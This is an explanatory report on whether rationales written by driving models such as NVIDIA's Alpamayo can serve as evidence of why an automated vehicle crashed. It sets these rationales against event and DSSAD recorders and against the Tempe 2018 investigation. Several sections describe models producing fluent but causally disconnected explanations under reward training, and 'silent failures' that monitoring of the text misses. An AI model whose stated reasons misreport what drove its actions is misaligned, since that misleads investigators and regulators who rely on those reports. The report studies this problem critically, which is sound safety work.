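# Model-generated driving rationales as evidence in crash investigation and safety certification

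## What is a driving rationale, and what could it be evidence of?

A driving rationale is a natural-language statement of why a vehicle acts as it does. It comes either from the model that drives the vehicle or from a separate explainer attached to that model. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model the company released in March 2026. When construction cones reached into the car's lane, the model wrote, "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". The same run that produces this sentence for people to read also produces a trajectory for the car's controller to follow. The trajectory is a list of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, that sets out where the car should be over the next 6.4 seconds.

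Suppose the car then hits a road worker. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes to establish their causes, or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, would start with recorder data. An event data recorder (EDR) keeps a few seconds of data such as speed and braking. Under the UN rules, an automated vehicle also needs a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs the system's states and events. The one thing missing from these records is a reason for the car's actions, which the sentence about the cones would seem to supply. Safety assessors would be tempted to use the sentence too, since they would like to know that the cones cause the system to move over. They judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, made of claims, reasoning and supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably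 safe for a stated use.

A rationale can be fluent, sensible and accurate about the road even if the car moved left for a different reason, for instance because the car ahead did.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least within set conditions. A traditional ADS has separate modules that find the objects around the car, predict where they will go, and plan a path. An end-to-end system replaces these modules with a single neural network that turns camera images directly into motion, so there is no intermediate list of objects to inspect. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end system that contains a language model. It takes in camera images and text and produces both language and a driving trajectory.

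A language model works on tokens, which are short units such as pieces of words, and generates them one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. Alpamayo also turns its images into tokens, adds the car's recent motion, and continues the sequence with the rationale. A second, smaller network, the action expert, produces the trajectory. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert has access to the values that the matching layer of the language model has stored for the whole sequence, including the images and rationale. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures, from which a simple model of vehicle motion computes the trajectory's points.

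The action expert, which steers the car, receives both the rationale and the images, but the architecture doesn't force it to use the rationale. Training might produce a model that steers using the rationale, or one that steers using only the images. The two would look the same from outside until someone altered the rationale and checked whether the steering changed.

### Five ways a rationale comes about

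Alpamayo belongs to a group of designs in which the text comes before the trajectory and feeds its decoder. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes an even tighter connection in AutoVLA, a research model. AutoVLA generates its path as a sequence of small movements from a fixed codebook, the same way it generates words, and the rationale comes just before them in the same sequence. The rationale is most likely to be part of the decision in a design like this.

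ORION, another research model, goes through three rounds of questions and answers (describe the scene, name the important objects, decide what to do). Its planner then receives a "planning token", a vector of numbers that condenses the model's internal state. Manalu and colleagues point out that the planner never takes the emitted text as input. The text and the path can still agree closely because both come from the same computation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench*, a test suite from Uber's autonomous vehicle group, that ORION's rationales and paths mostly agree, and that shuffling the words of a rationale into nonsense did not change its effect on the path.

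The oldest arrangement is a separate explainer trained on human commentary. In 2018, Kim and colleagues built a network that turned driving video into text, training it on BDD-X, a small dataset of explanations that people had written for drivers' behaviour. They aligned the explainer's visual attention with the driving network's so that both would focus on the same parts of the image. The explanations still came from a different network than the one driving. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) objected that the explainer was opaque, so anyone who doubted its account had no further way to check it.

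A rationale can also be an answer to a question asked after the event. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), the model's catalogue entry, lists user question answering among its features, and in its guide to the later Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA suggests that developers use such questions to inspect why a driving policy behaved as it did. An investigator could do the same with footage from a crash. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about driving scenes, illustrates the procedure. Its prompt for Alpamayo 1.5 describes the model as an expert assistant "analyzing camera footage from a self-driving vehicle", supplies images from four cameras at four moments, and requests an answer with a few sentences of reasoning. The response is new text, generated under a new prompt about footage of the drive, and the computation that steered the car need not have contained anything like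 it. Replay, running the same model version again on the recorded inputs, is a stronger procedure because it repeats the driving computation itself.

Finally, software can compute an explanation from a transparent planner or by simulation. IGP2 is a planner that infers the goals of nearby drivers and searches over manoeuvres in steps that can be inspected. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a method that goes further and extracts causes. In its running example, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows. CEMA rolls the scene back to before the lane change and simulates many possible continuations. For each one, it records what the other vehicles did, how well the car met its goals and whether it changed lanes. A simple classifier then finds which features best predict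 the lane change, and those become the stated causes. When asked why the car changed lanes, the system answers "To decrease the time to reach the goal". When asked why that was faster, it answers "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating."

This kind of explanation rests on an experiment that others can rerun, which no other kind on this list offers by default. However, it needs a model that can simulate the scene forward, and errors in that model can make the explanation wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues also tested CEMA in simulations where the car had full knowledge of its surroundings, so their results don't cover a crash that began with an undetected pedestrian. In an intermediate approach, Omeiza and colleagues recorded a driving instructor's spoken commentary in London, annotated three hours of the video, and fitted decision trees to predict the vehicle's action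 from its surroundings. The explanation is based on the branch the tree took, so it describes the tree exactly but only approximates whatever drove the car.

### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1

The best documented case is Alpamayo-R1, since renamed Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its rationales, called Chain of Causation, begin as labels on recorded human driving. NVIDIA chose clips in which the car visibly responds to something, such as a lead vehicle stopping or an obstacle in the lane, and marked a keyframe in each, usually half a second before the response begins. A human annotator first watches the two seconds up to the keyframe and lists whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian, a red light or a narrowing road. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the car's first decision from a fixed set of options (at most one for speed and one for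 steering), and writes a sentence linking that decision to items listed in the first stage. The two stages are meant to keep later events out of the explanation. Annotators of earlier datasets often saw the whole clip at once, and some of their explanations cited events that came after the decision.

Roughly a tenth of the labels are human-verified. GPT-5 and similar models produced the rest by the same procedure, with the car's recorded path as an extra input. GPT-5 also graded label quality using true-or-false questions on 2,000 samples, and its grades matched human reviewers' grades 92% of the time.

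In this procedure, the annotator, human or machine, sees what the car did and picks the most sensible cause from what was in view, without anyone asking the driver. The label is therefore a well-informed outsider's guess. A model that reproduced such labels perfectly would have learned what an observer would write about a manoeuvre, but the labels are not evidence that the model's own manoeuvre has that cause.

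The model then undergoes supervised training on 700,000 labelled video segments. Given a scene, it learns to make the labelled sentence and the human driver's path as probable as possible. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(reason, action | scene), where π is the probability the model assigns. NVIDIA itself notes that after this stage the model may invent causes that are not in the scene, and that its sentence and path may contradict each other because the objective does not compare them.

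Reinforcement learning is the remedy. The model generates several outputs for one scene, a reward function scores them, and training shifts probability towards those that beat the group's average. The reward has three parts:

- A large reasoning model compares the rationale with the label and grades it from 0 to 5, for the behaviour described and for the causes cited.
- A set of rules translates the trajectory into simple actions ("gentle decelerate", "steer left"), extracts the intended behaviour from the rationale, and awards 1 if they match in both speed and steering, otherwise 0.
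- A trajectory score penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA switched these on one after another:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Reasoning-action consistency (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

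The gains NVIDIA advertises, 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency, compare the third row with the first. The second row matters most to an investigator because it shows that rewarding only good explanations made them much better as explanations but less accurate predictors of what the car would do. NVIDIA describes this risk as "fluent but causally disconnected explanations".

The consistency reward repaired the match between sentence and path, but both scores measure exactly what the training rewarded. NVIDIA also ran this comparison on a version with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the released model has ten billion. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, and reinforcement learning arrived with Alpamayo 1.5. The score also doesn't show why the match improved, because it rises by the same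 amount whether the path has come to follow the sentence or the sentence has come to anticipate a path that the images determine anyway.

### Do cars on the road generate rationales?

NVIDIA has driven a test car through city traffic using Alpamayo-R1, with rationales appearing as the car waited at a red light and then turned. For production cars, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet last updated in August, states that the published Alpamayo models run in the cloud as teachers. A carmaker distils one, which means training a much smaller student model to imitate it, and puts the student in the car. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Limited memory in the car makes distillation hard to avoid. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the model card of the newest and largest version, reports a peak of more than 70 gigabytes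 of graphics memory, and the in-car computer has 64.

Whoever trains a student decides whether it will generate any text, and speed is a good engineering reason to leave the text out. In NVIDIA's timing of Alpamayo-R1, a planning cycle took 99 milliseconds, 70 of which went to generating forty tokens of rationale. A version without text took 29. *NVIDIA Releases Open Reasoning Model for Autonomous Vehicles* warns, "Compression usually keeps the behavior and loses the account of why." If that happens, investigators could still run the crash footage through the teacher and obtain a rationale, but it would come from a model that was not driving. NVIDIA's timetable covers only its own model family, so it does not show what other manufacturers' cars generate.

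### Four propositions

Someone might offer the rationale "slow down for the pedestrian at the crosswalk" as evidence for any of four claims, and each claim requires the rationale to have a different property.

| Proposition | In the example | Property it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The object was there | A pedestrian was at the crosswalk | Scene accuracy: whether the rationale correctly describes what was on the road |
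| The model registered it | The pedestrian's image left a trace inside the network | Scene accuracy in part, plus a test that removes the pedestrian |
| The model intended the manoeuvre | The planned trajectory slows down | Action consistency: whether the trajectory does what the rationale says it will do |
| This was the reason | The pedestrian caused the slowing | Faithfulness: whether the stated reason is what caused the action |

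"Intended" is shorthand here for what the planned trajectory contains. Plausibility, meaning whether a rationale convinces a human reader, is the property a reader notices first, but it is not in the table because it supports none of the four items there.

Camera footage is better evidence of the pedestrian's presence than a rationale is, and the trajectory, if it was stored, is better evidence of the planned manoeuvre. A rationale can add evidence only on the other two propositions, which are also the hardest to check.

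A correct mention of a pedestrian is some evidence that the model registered the pedestrian, though crosswalks and pedestrians appear together often enough that a model could mention a pedestrian just because there is a crosswalk. The mention also shows at most that the pedestrian affected the language side of the model, and the action expert may not have used that information. A missing mention is weaker evidence than it seems that the model failed to register the pedestrian. NVIDIA's labelling rules tell annotators to include only what bears on the decision and to prefer the immediate cause. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, for example, annotators should give the other car as the reason for stopping. A model trained on such labels will leave out many things it has registered.

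The last proposition, about the reason, could mean either that the sentence helped to produce the trajectory or that it correctly reports what did. An investigator needs only the second claim. If the pedestrian's image caused both the slowing and the sentence, the sentence is a true report even if deleting it would not have changed the trajectory. Both claims call for a counterfactual test, which changes one thing and checks whether the output changes as the rationale implies. An investigator would test the first claim by changing a phrase in the rationale and the second by changing the pedestrian in the image.

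Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, turn these properties into formulas, and the results depend heavily on how each property is defined. For scene accuracy, they divide the number of objects the rationale names correctly by the number that are either named or nearby and relevant. If a pedestrian, a lead car and a parked car are all in range and the rationale names only the pedestrian, it scores one third, even if the pedestrian was the only reason for the planned action. For action consistency, "stop" counts as true if the planned speed ends below 0.5 metres per second, and a turn counts as true if the path shifts more than a metre to the stated side. For faithfulness, they blur and partly cover the front camera images and check whether the path and the rationale change. If only the path changes, they call it a "silent failure", which is a useful category because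 anyone monitoring the text would miss it. If both change, they call the response faithful, which is generous because blur could affect the rationale and the path separately.

They also propose a general condition for perfect faithfulness, I(R; T | X) ≈ 0, meaning that once the scene X is known, the rationale R carries no further information about the trajectory T. This condition is backwards for a model like Alpamayo, which samples its rationales with some randomness, so two runs on one scene can produce different rationales. If the rationale guides the trajectory, the two trajectories should differ accordingly, and I(R; T | X) should be well above zero. A rationale that the action expert ignored completely could score zero.

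### Who has proposed using explanations as evidence

NVIDIA's claims concern development and certification, not crash evidence. The company describes Alpamayo's decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". Its fact sheet says the rationales feed into NVIDIA's safety workflow, support work under ISO/PAS 8800 (a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles), and help engineers tell whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action. NVIDIA's web page *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) also says the rationales improve safety auditing. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* goes further. It predicts that regulators and courts will want reasons, and presents a car that can justify a swerve as easier to certify and defend.

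Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute, a co-author of the decision-tree work, writes explicitly that post-hoc explanations can serve as evidence of an accident's causes. The claim appears on a page for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomous systems, and Kunze makes it with the death of Elaine Herzberg in mind, a pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The explanations Kunze describes contain the vehicle's observations of other road users and traffic signs, and the road rules it acted on. They contain much more than a one-sentence rationale does, and they require a system from which such observations can be read.

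The most developed proposal came from a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. The group worked from January 2020 to September 2022, had more than 350 participants, and organised its thinking around what it called the Molly Problem. A young girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when a self-driving vehicle with nobody in it hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. The problem is how the driving software can explain what happened. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a slide deck from the group's chair, Bryn Balcombe, breaks this down into whether the software understood the situation, whether it understood the hazard, and whether it acted to reduce the risk.

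In a survey reported in the same slides, which don't give the number of respondents, 99% expected such a vehicle to recall the time and place of the collision, 96% whether it detected Molly, 91% whether it detected her as a human, and 98% when it took mitigating action. No item covered the software's reason for what it did. As a remedy, the group proposed a common data format in which any automated driving system would publish its internal picture of the world. The format would list an identifier, position, speed, classification and level of confidence for each road user, and it would contain no sentences.

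## What do crash recorders store, and what do they leave unexplained?

An event data recorder (EDR) usually sits in the module that fires the airbags. It keeps overwriting a short buffer of vehicle data and saves the contents only after an "event". The US regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, defines an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or fires a restraint such as an airbag, whichever comes first.

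This definition works well for collisions between cars but poorly for collisions with pedestrians. If an 1,800-kilogram car strikes an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move on together, by conservation of momentum the car keeps 1,800/1,880 of its speed and loses about 2 km/h. Emergency braking takes off roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is still below the threshold, so the EDR may record nothing unless an airbag fires or the manufacturer has chosen a more sensitive trigger.

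NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest revision of the regulation, lists fifteen elements that every EDR must store. Most describe the crash itself, including how much speed the car lost, when the airbags fired and whether the driver wore a belt. Only three are recorded repeatedly before impact: speed, throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on. The regulation covers steering, anti-lock braking and stability control only in vehicles that already record them. None of the fifteen mandatory elements shows whether a person or a computer applied the brake.

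For years, crash recorders stored five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, in response to a mandate from Congress. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between readings at the old rate and 1.4 metres at the new one. NHTSA had found that five seconds of data often missed critical manoeuvres at intersections, such as a rolling stop, while 20 seconds would cover up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection.

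The 2024 amendment was due to apply to all new EDR-equipped vehicles from September 1, 2027. Manufacturers petitioned against that date, and in May 2026 NHTSA replaced it with a phase-in:

| Production period | Share of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| September 2028 to August 2029 | 25% |
| September 2029 to August 2030 | 50% |
| September 2030 to August 2031 | 75% |
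| From September 1, 2031 | 100% |

Small-volume manufacturers have until September 2032, and makers of altered or multi-stage vehicles until September 2033. The regulation still doesn't require vehicles to have an EDR, though Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group that opposed the delay, told NHTSA that over 99% of them do. Because cars stay in use for many years, investigators will be working with five-second recordings well into the 2030s.

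The UN equivalent, Regulation No. 160, applies to cars and light vans. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, date and time from the recorded data, so an investigator has to link the file to the crash by other means. The regulation also doesn't require manufacturers to add sensors just to supply missing data. Its drafting group is now working on amendments, and in March 2026 it chose ten readings a second rather than two, despite industry objections, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle rulemaking. The group is also discussing when a collision with a vulnerable road user should trigger the recorder, which is directly relevant to the pedestrian case.

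### The recorder for automated driving

An event data recorder (EDR) records what the car did, but not which system or person was in control. The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records part of that missing information. Its rules are in an annex to UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, and in the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation No. 185 at its session of June 22–26, 2026, according to the forum's host, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2026).

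One of the two kinds of data a DSSAD keeps is a log of time-stamped events. Examples in UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* include the automated system's activation and deactivation, its exit from the conditions it was designed for, and its fallback responses (what it does when it can't continue normally). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that the log can confirm that the automated system was in control at the time of a crash. In that case, liability in Great Britain would fall on the company authorised to answer for the system instead of the person in the car.

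The second kind is time-series data, which the DSSAD saves only around a triggering event. TRL gives a collision and a fallback that the system itself began as examples. A detected collision is a better trigger for pedestrian crashes than a fixed change in speed, provided the vehicle can detect such a light impact.

The time series includes vehicle dynamics and sensor information. In February 2026, *DSSAD* (EC, Germany, Netherlands, and UK, 2026) proposed text on "detected objects" and on how precise the data should be, and the drafting group approved definitions for detected objects at its meeting that month. The draft annex had left blank whether camera images were compulsory. In April, a correction, *ADS* (UNECE, 2026), filled in "Mandatory", with a recording interval from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. UNECE made the same correction to the Global Technical Regulation.

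Seven seconds is slightly longer than the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead, so the images would cover the whole period in which it was planning a trajectory up to the collision. They would miss an earlier mistake, such as choosing the wrong lane half a minute before.

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the annex and its amendments mention neither a planned trajectory nor a reason for any action. The event log comes closest to providing a reason. If it shows that the system left its permitted conditions and began a fallback a moment later, an investigator can reasonably infer that the exit prompted the fallback. But this works only for changes of mode, whereas a rationale would explain ordinary driving, such as slowing down, swerving or keeping the same speed.

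A traditional system plans its path from a list of detected objects, which the recorder can copy. A VLA model has no such list. Its manufacturer could run a separate object detector on the same images and store the results, but the recording might then include a pedestrian that the network steering the car had missed. An investigator would need to know whether the recorded objects came from the system's own planning list or from a separate detector before drawing conclusions from them.

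Investigators also need to retrieve the data. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows storage on or off the vehicle if the data are readily available through an interface that follows a public standard. In the United States, no federal rule yet requires a DSSAD. When a committee of the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its DSSAD standard along with the EDR changes, NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the proposal. The agency treats the two recorders as "distinct systems with separate regulatory trajectories". If the US votes for a global regulation with DSSAD requirements, NHTSA must begin a rulemaking to consider them, but it does not have to adopt them.

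### Arguments about triggers, volume and access

The carmakers' association OICA and the European suppliers' association CLEPA have contested how much the recorder should save, and when. Their clearest objection concerns trucks and buses, whose EDRs work differently from those in cars. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argue that sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration is the worst of these because it is too sensitive a trigger for a recorder that has to store time series over several months. A truck that brakes hard every day would keep triggering recordings when there was no crash. They prefer to trigger recording with a detected collision, together with either an optional signal from the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

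This complaint about triggers is reasonable. It also shows where the data volume comes from, because each false alarm saves another set of images and sensor data. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk in June, describes the necessary resolution as an open question and predicts that visual recording will consist mainly of camera images, partly because of data volume. Resolution affects how much an investigator can see. At 50 km/h, a car is 97 metres from the point of impact when the images begin. If the stored image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 120 degrees, a pedestrian standing at that point would be no more than about ten pixels tall.

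American manufacturers have other objections. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA in February that the draft global regulation would open DSSAD data to "authorized entities" without defining who they are or what legal process they must follow. It also objected to showing some of the data, including location, on the car's infotainment screen. Its broadest worry is that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data would together form a large body of evidence, which opponents in a lawsuit have wide powers to demand under US civil procedure. The Alliance still supported the regulation, but asked for protections when the US implements it.

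Regulators want a second phase that records more, possibly including near misses. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, an index of the drafting papers, lists a November 2025 European Commission proposal for a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 20 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. A recorder with this trigger would save data whenever the time fell below some limit, even if the car then stopped before hitting anything. OICA and CLEPA filed a position paper on the idea. By March 2026 the group had concluded that it first needed to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety.

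Near misses would also be useful for judging rationales. A single crash shows how the software treated one pedestrian at a crosswalk, but a few hundred near misses would show whether it usually slows for pedestrians.

GlobalAutoRegs also lists a Japanese proposal from January 2026 for additional data elements in the second phase. The group put its second-phase documents on the agenda for a meeting in Berlin in October. The second phase could in principle add a planned trajectory or a rationale to the rules.

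China's GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard for data recording in automated vehicles, began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026. Like the UN annex, it separates time-stamped events from recordings of a stretch of time. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) describes J3197, a voluntary counterpart from the engineering society SAE. J3197 sets a minimum list of data elements, a common format and thresholds for triggering. SAE argues for it on the grounds that, with no human driver, the automated system "could be the only witness of a collision event". However, J3197 offers a standard set of data for reconstructing what happened, whereas people can also ask a human witness why it happened.

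### What an investigator can establish from the recordings

Existing recorders provide good evidence of whether the object was there, but they are steadily less useful for the other three propositions that a rationale might support.

| Recording | The object was there | The model registered it | The model intended the manoeuvre | This was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | No | No | No, only what the car did | No |
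| DSSAD event log | No | No | Only for changes of mode, such as a fallback | At most a hint, for a fallback |
| DSSAD detected objects | Probably, as detectors make errors | Yes, if the model that steers uses the list | No | No |
| DSSAD images | Usually, if the resolution is high enough | No | No | No |

Suppose a car with both recorders hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The event log shows that the automated system was active throughout. The images show the pedestrian stepping off the kerb four seconds before impact, and she appears among the detected objects half a second later. The car holds its speed until one second before impact and then brakes hard. This record is detailed by the standards of road crashes, but it doesn't explain why the car held its speed for two and a half seconds after detecting her.

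The system may have predicted that she would stop and let the car pass. It may have classed her correctly but placed her in the wrong lane. It may have planned to brake at once but been delayed by a fault between the computer and the brakes. Or it may have ignored her and braked for the car in front. All four explanations fit the same recording, but they call for different repairs. A stored trajectory would help identify the brake fault by showing whether the system had planned to slow down earlier, but it would not distinguish the other three, which all involve a plan to keep going.

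A rationale from the same moment might read "keep speed since the pedestrian is yielding", which would clearly point to the first explanation. This makes rationales appealing as evidence, but an unfaithful one would point to the same explanation just as clearly while the real fault lay elsewhere.

### Would the rationales fit?

Storage is an obvious possible explanation for the absence of rationales, and it is easy to check. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds for a planning cycle in NVIDIA's timing, so a car running it could generate about ten rationales a second, or 200 over the 20 seconds that the new US rule covers. Allow 150 bytes for each, which is generous given that Alpamayo's sentence about the construction cones takes 67. The total is

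200 × 150 bytes = 30,000 bytes, or about 30 kilobytes.

The planned trajectories would need somewhat more space. Each has 64 points with two four-byte coordinates per point, or 512 bytes in total, so 200 trajectories would take about 100 kilobytes.

These amounts are trivial for a DSSAD. At just one 100-kilobyte image per second, the 14 seconds of mandatory images would take 1.4 megabytes, nearly fifty times as much as the rationales. A real recorder would probably store several images per second.

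In an EDR, by contrast, the rationales would take up fifty times as much space as the three mandatory pre-crash series. Those series amount to 600 readings, at ten a second for 20 seconds, and this comparison assumes one byte per reading. The extra data matters because the EDR's buffer loses its contents when the power fails, as it may in a crash, so the module needs a capacitor with enough charge to copy everything to permanent memory. Suppliers told NHTSA that the move to 20 seconds might require larger or additional capacitors, which would affect circuit boards and housings. Still, NHTSA put the cost of the whole upgrade at between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. Engineers could make room for text in an EDR if they had to, but the DSSAD is the more natural place for it.

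The recorders probably leave out rationales because the rules apply to every kind of automated driving system, and most designs generate no text. Data volume alone doesn't explain the omission. The global regulation was meant to be technology neutral, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation noted with approval. A mandatory field for reasons would either exclude those designs or push their manufacturers to add an explainer just to fill it, and such an explainer would be the least likely to reflect what steered the car. For the US rule, Congress asked NHTSA the narrower question of how long an EDR should record, and the agency answered it without adding anything specific to automated driving.

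Manufacturers also have little incentive to store rationales voluntarily. A company that already worries about speed and braking data in lawsuits would have more to fear from a plain-English rationale, generated two seconds before impact, that gives a bad reason for not slowing down.

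## How do investigators find out why an automated vehicle crashed?

Two US agencies investigate these crashes, for different purposes. The NTSB investigates why a particular crash happened in order to prevent others. It determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which the recipients can reject. It doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. NHTSA looks for defects that may affect every vehicle of a given type. It can inspect vehicles, compel a company to answer specific questions, impose fines and order recalls.

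The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents, so it draws on technical experts from the companies involved. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, a company that becomes a "party" to an investigation may not send lawyers. It sends technical staff, who report to the NTSB, help gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. They may also propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

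Keeping facts separate from analysis is harder with software, because the people best able to read a driving system's logs are usually the people who built it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the three members of the group that examined the car's automation as an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior adviser from Volvo, which made the car.

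### Crash reports written by companies

NHTSA learns of many crashes from manufacturers and operators. Its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires them to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully responsible. Under the version of the rules that applied to the robotaxi company Cruise, described in its 2024 settlement with NHTSA (*Consent Order*), a company had to report within one day of learning of a crash, update the report on the tenth day, and update it again the following month if it had learned anything material.

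The form includes a narrative field for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". NHTSA therefore already receives plain-English accounts of what automated vehicles did. Employees write these accounts after the crash, on behalf of a company that has an interest in how the crash is described.

NHTSA replaced that version with an amended order that took effect in June 2025. The earlier reports contain errors even in simple fields, and NHTSA notes that companies sometimes classified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse. The public versions are also redacted. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* (September 2026) described how the website Electrek matched redacted Tesla reports to two October 2025 crashes, in Arizona and Florida. In each case a Tesla stopped in the middle of a freeway, another vehicle hit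 it, and a driver died. The reports suggest that a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, but that doesn't explain why either car stopped.

### Tempe, 2018: an explanation built from logs

Uber's driving system had separate modules that detected objects, classified them and predicted their paths, and it logged the results. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) turns those logs into a timeline of how the software treated Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road:

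| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | System's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
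| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

These entries show what the software computed. To explain why, investigators also needed the design rules, which Uber's staff could supply. The system predicted an object's path from its class, which suggested a likely goal, and from its previous positions. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each reclassification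 the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's vehicle responded late because the company was worried about false alarms. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually.

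Investigators could check each step of this explanation against a log entry or a design rule, but a VLA model may not provide either. The speed column of the same timeline shows how a rationale could go wrong, even though it seems to provide what is missing.

The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact, while the software was mostly classifying Herzberg as a bicycle. The NTSB found that the car began slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Anyone who had only the video and the speed would conclude that it was slowing for Herzberg. An explainer trained on labels that match manoeuvres with visible causes, as Alpamayo's do, might easily have written "slow down for the cyclist ahead". That rationale would have been consistent with the trajectory and close to accurate about the scene, but it would have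 given the wrong reason for slowing.

The NTSB also checked Uber's logs against data from Volvo's control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the crash. The two sources agreed on the car's motion. Investigators could not use the modules to confirm the classifications because Volvo's collision-avoidance system was switched off, so they relied on data and a playback that Uber provided.

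Investigators also had to check the video against the scene. NTSB investigators went to the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was much better than the forward footage suggested. Herzberg appears in the footage only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable, but in a police test at the site, a driver could see an officer standing in for her from 637 feet away.

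The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that displayed the driving system's status. An inward-facing camera confirmed that she was looking down. But the tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. Her statement was accurate about where she was looking but gave a false reason for it, much like a rationale that describes a manoeuvre correctly but misstates why it was made.

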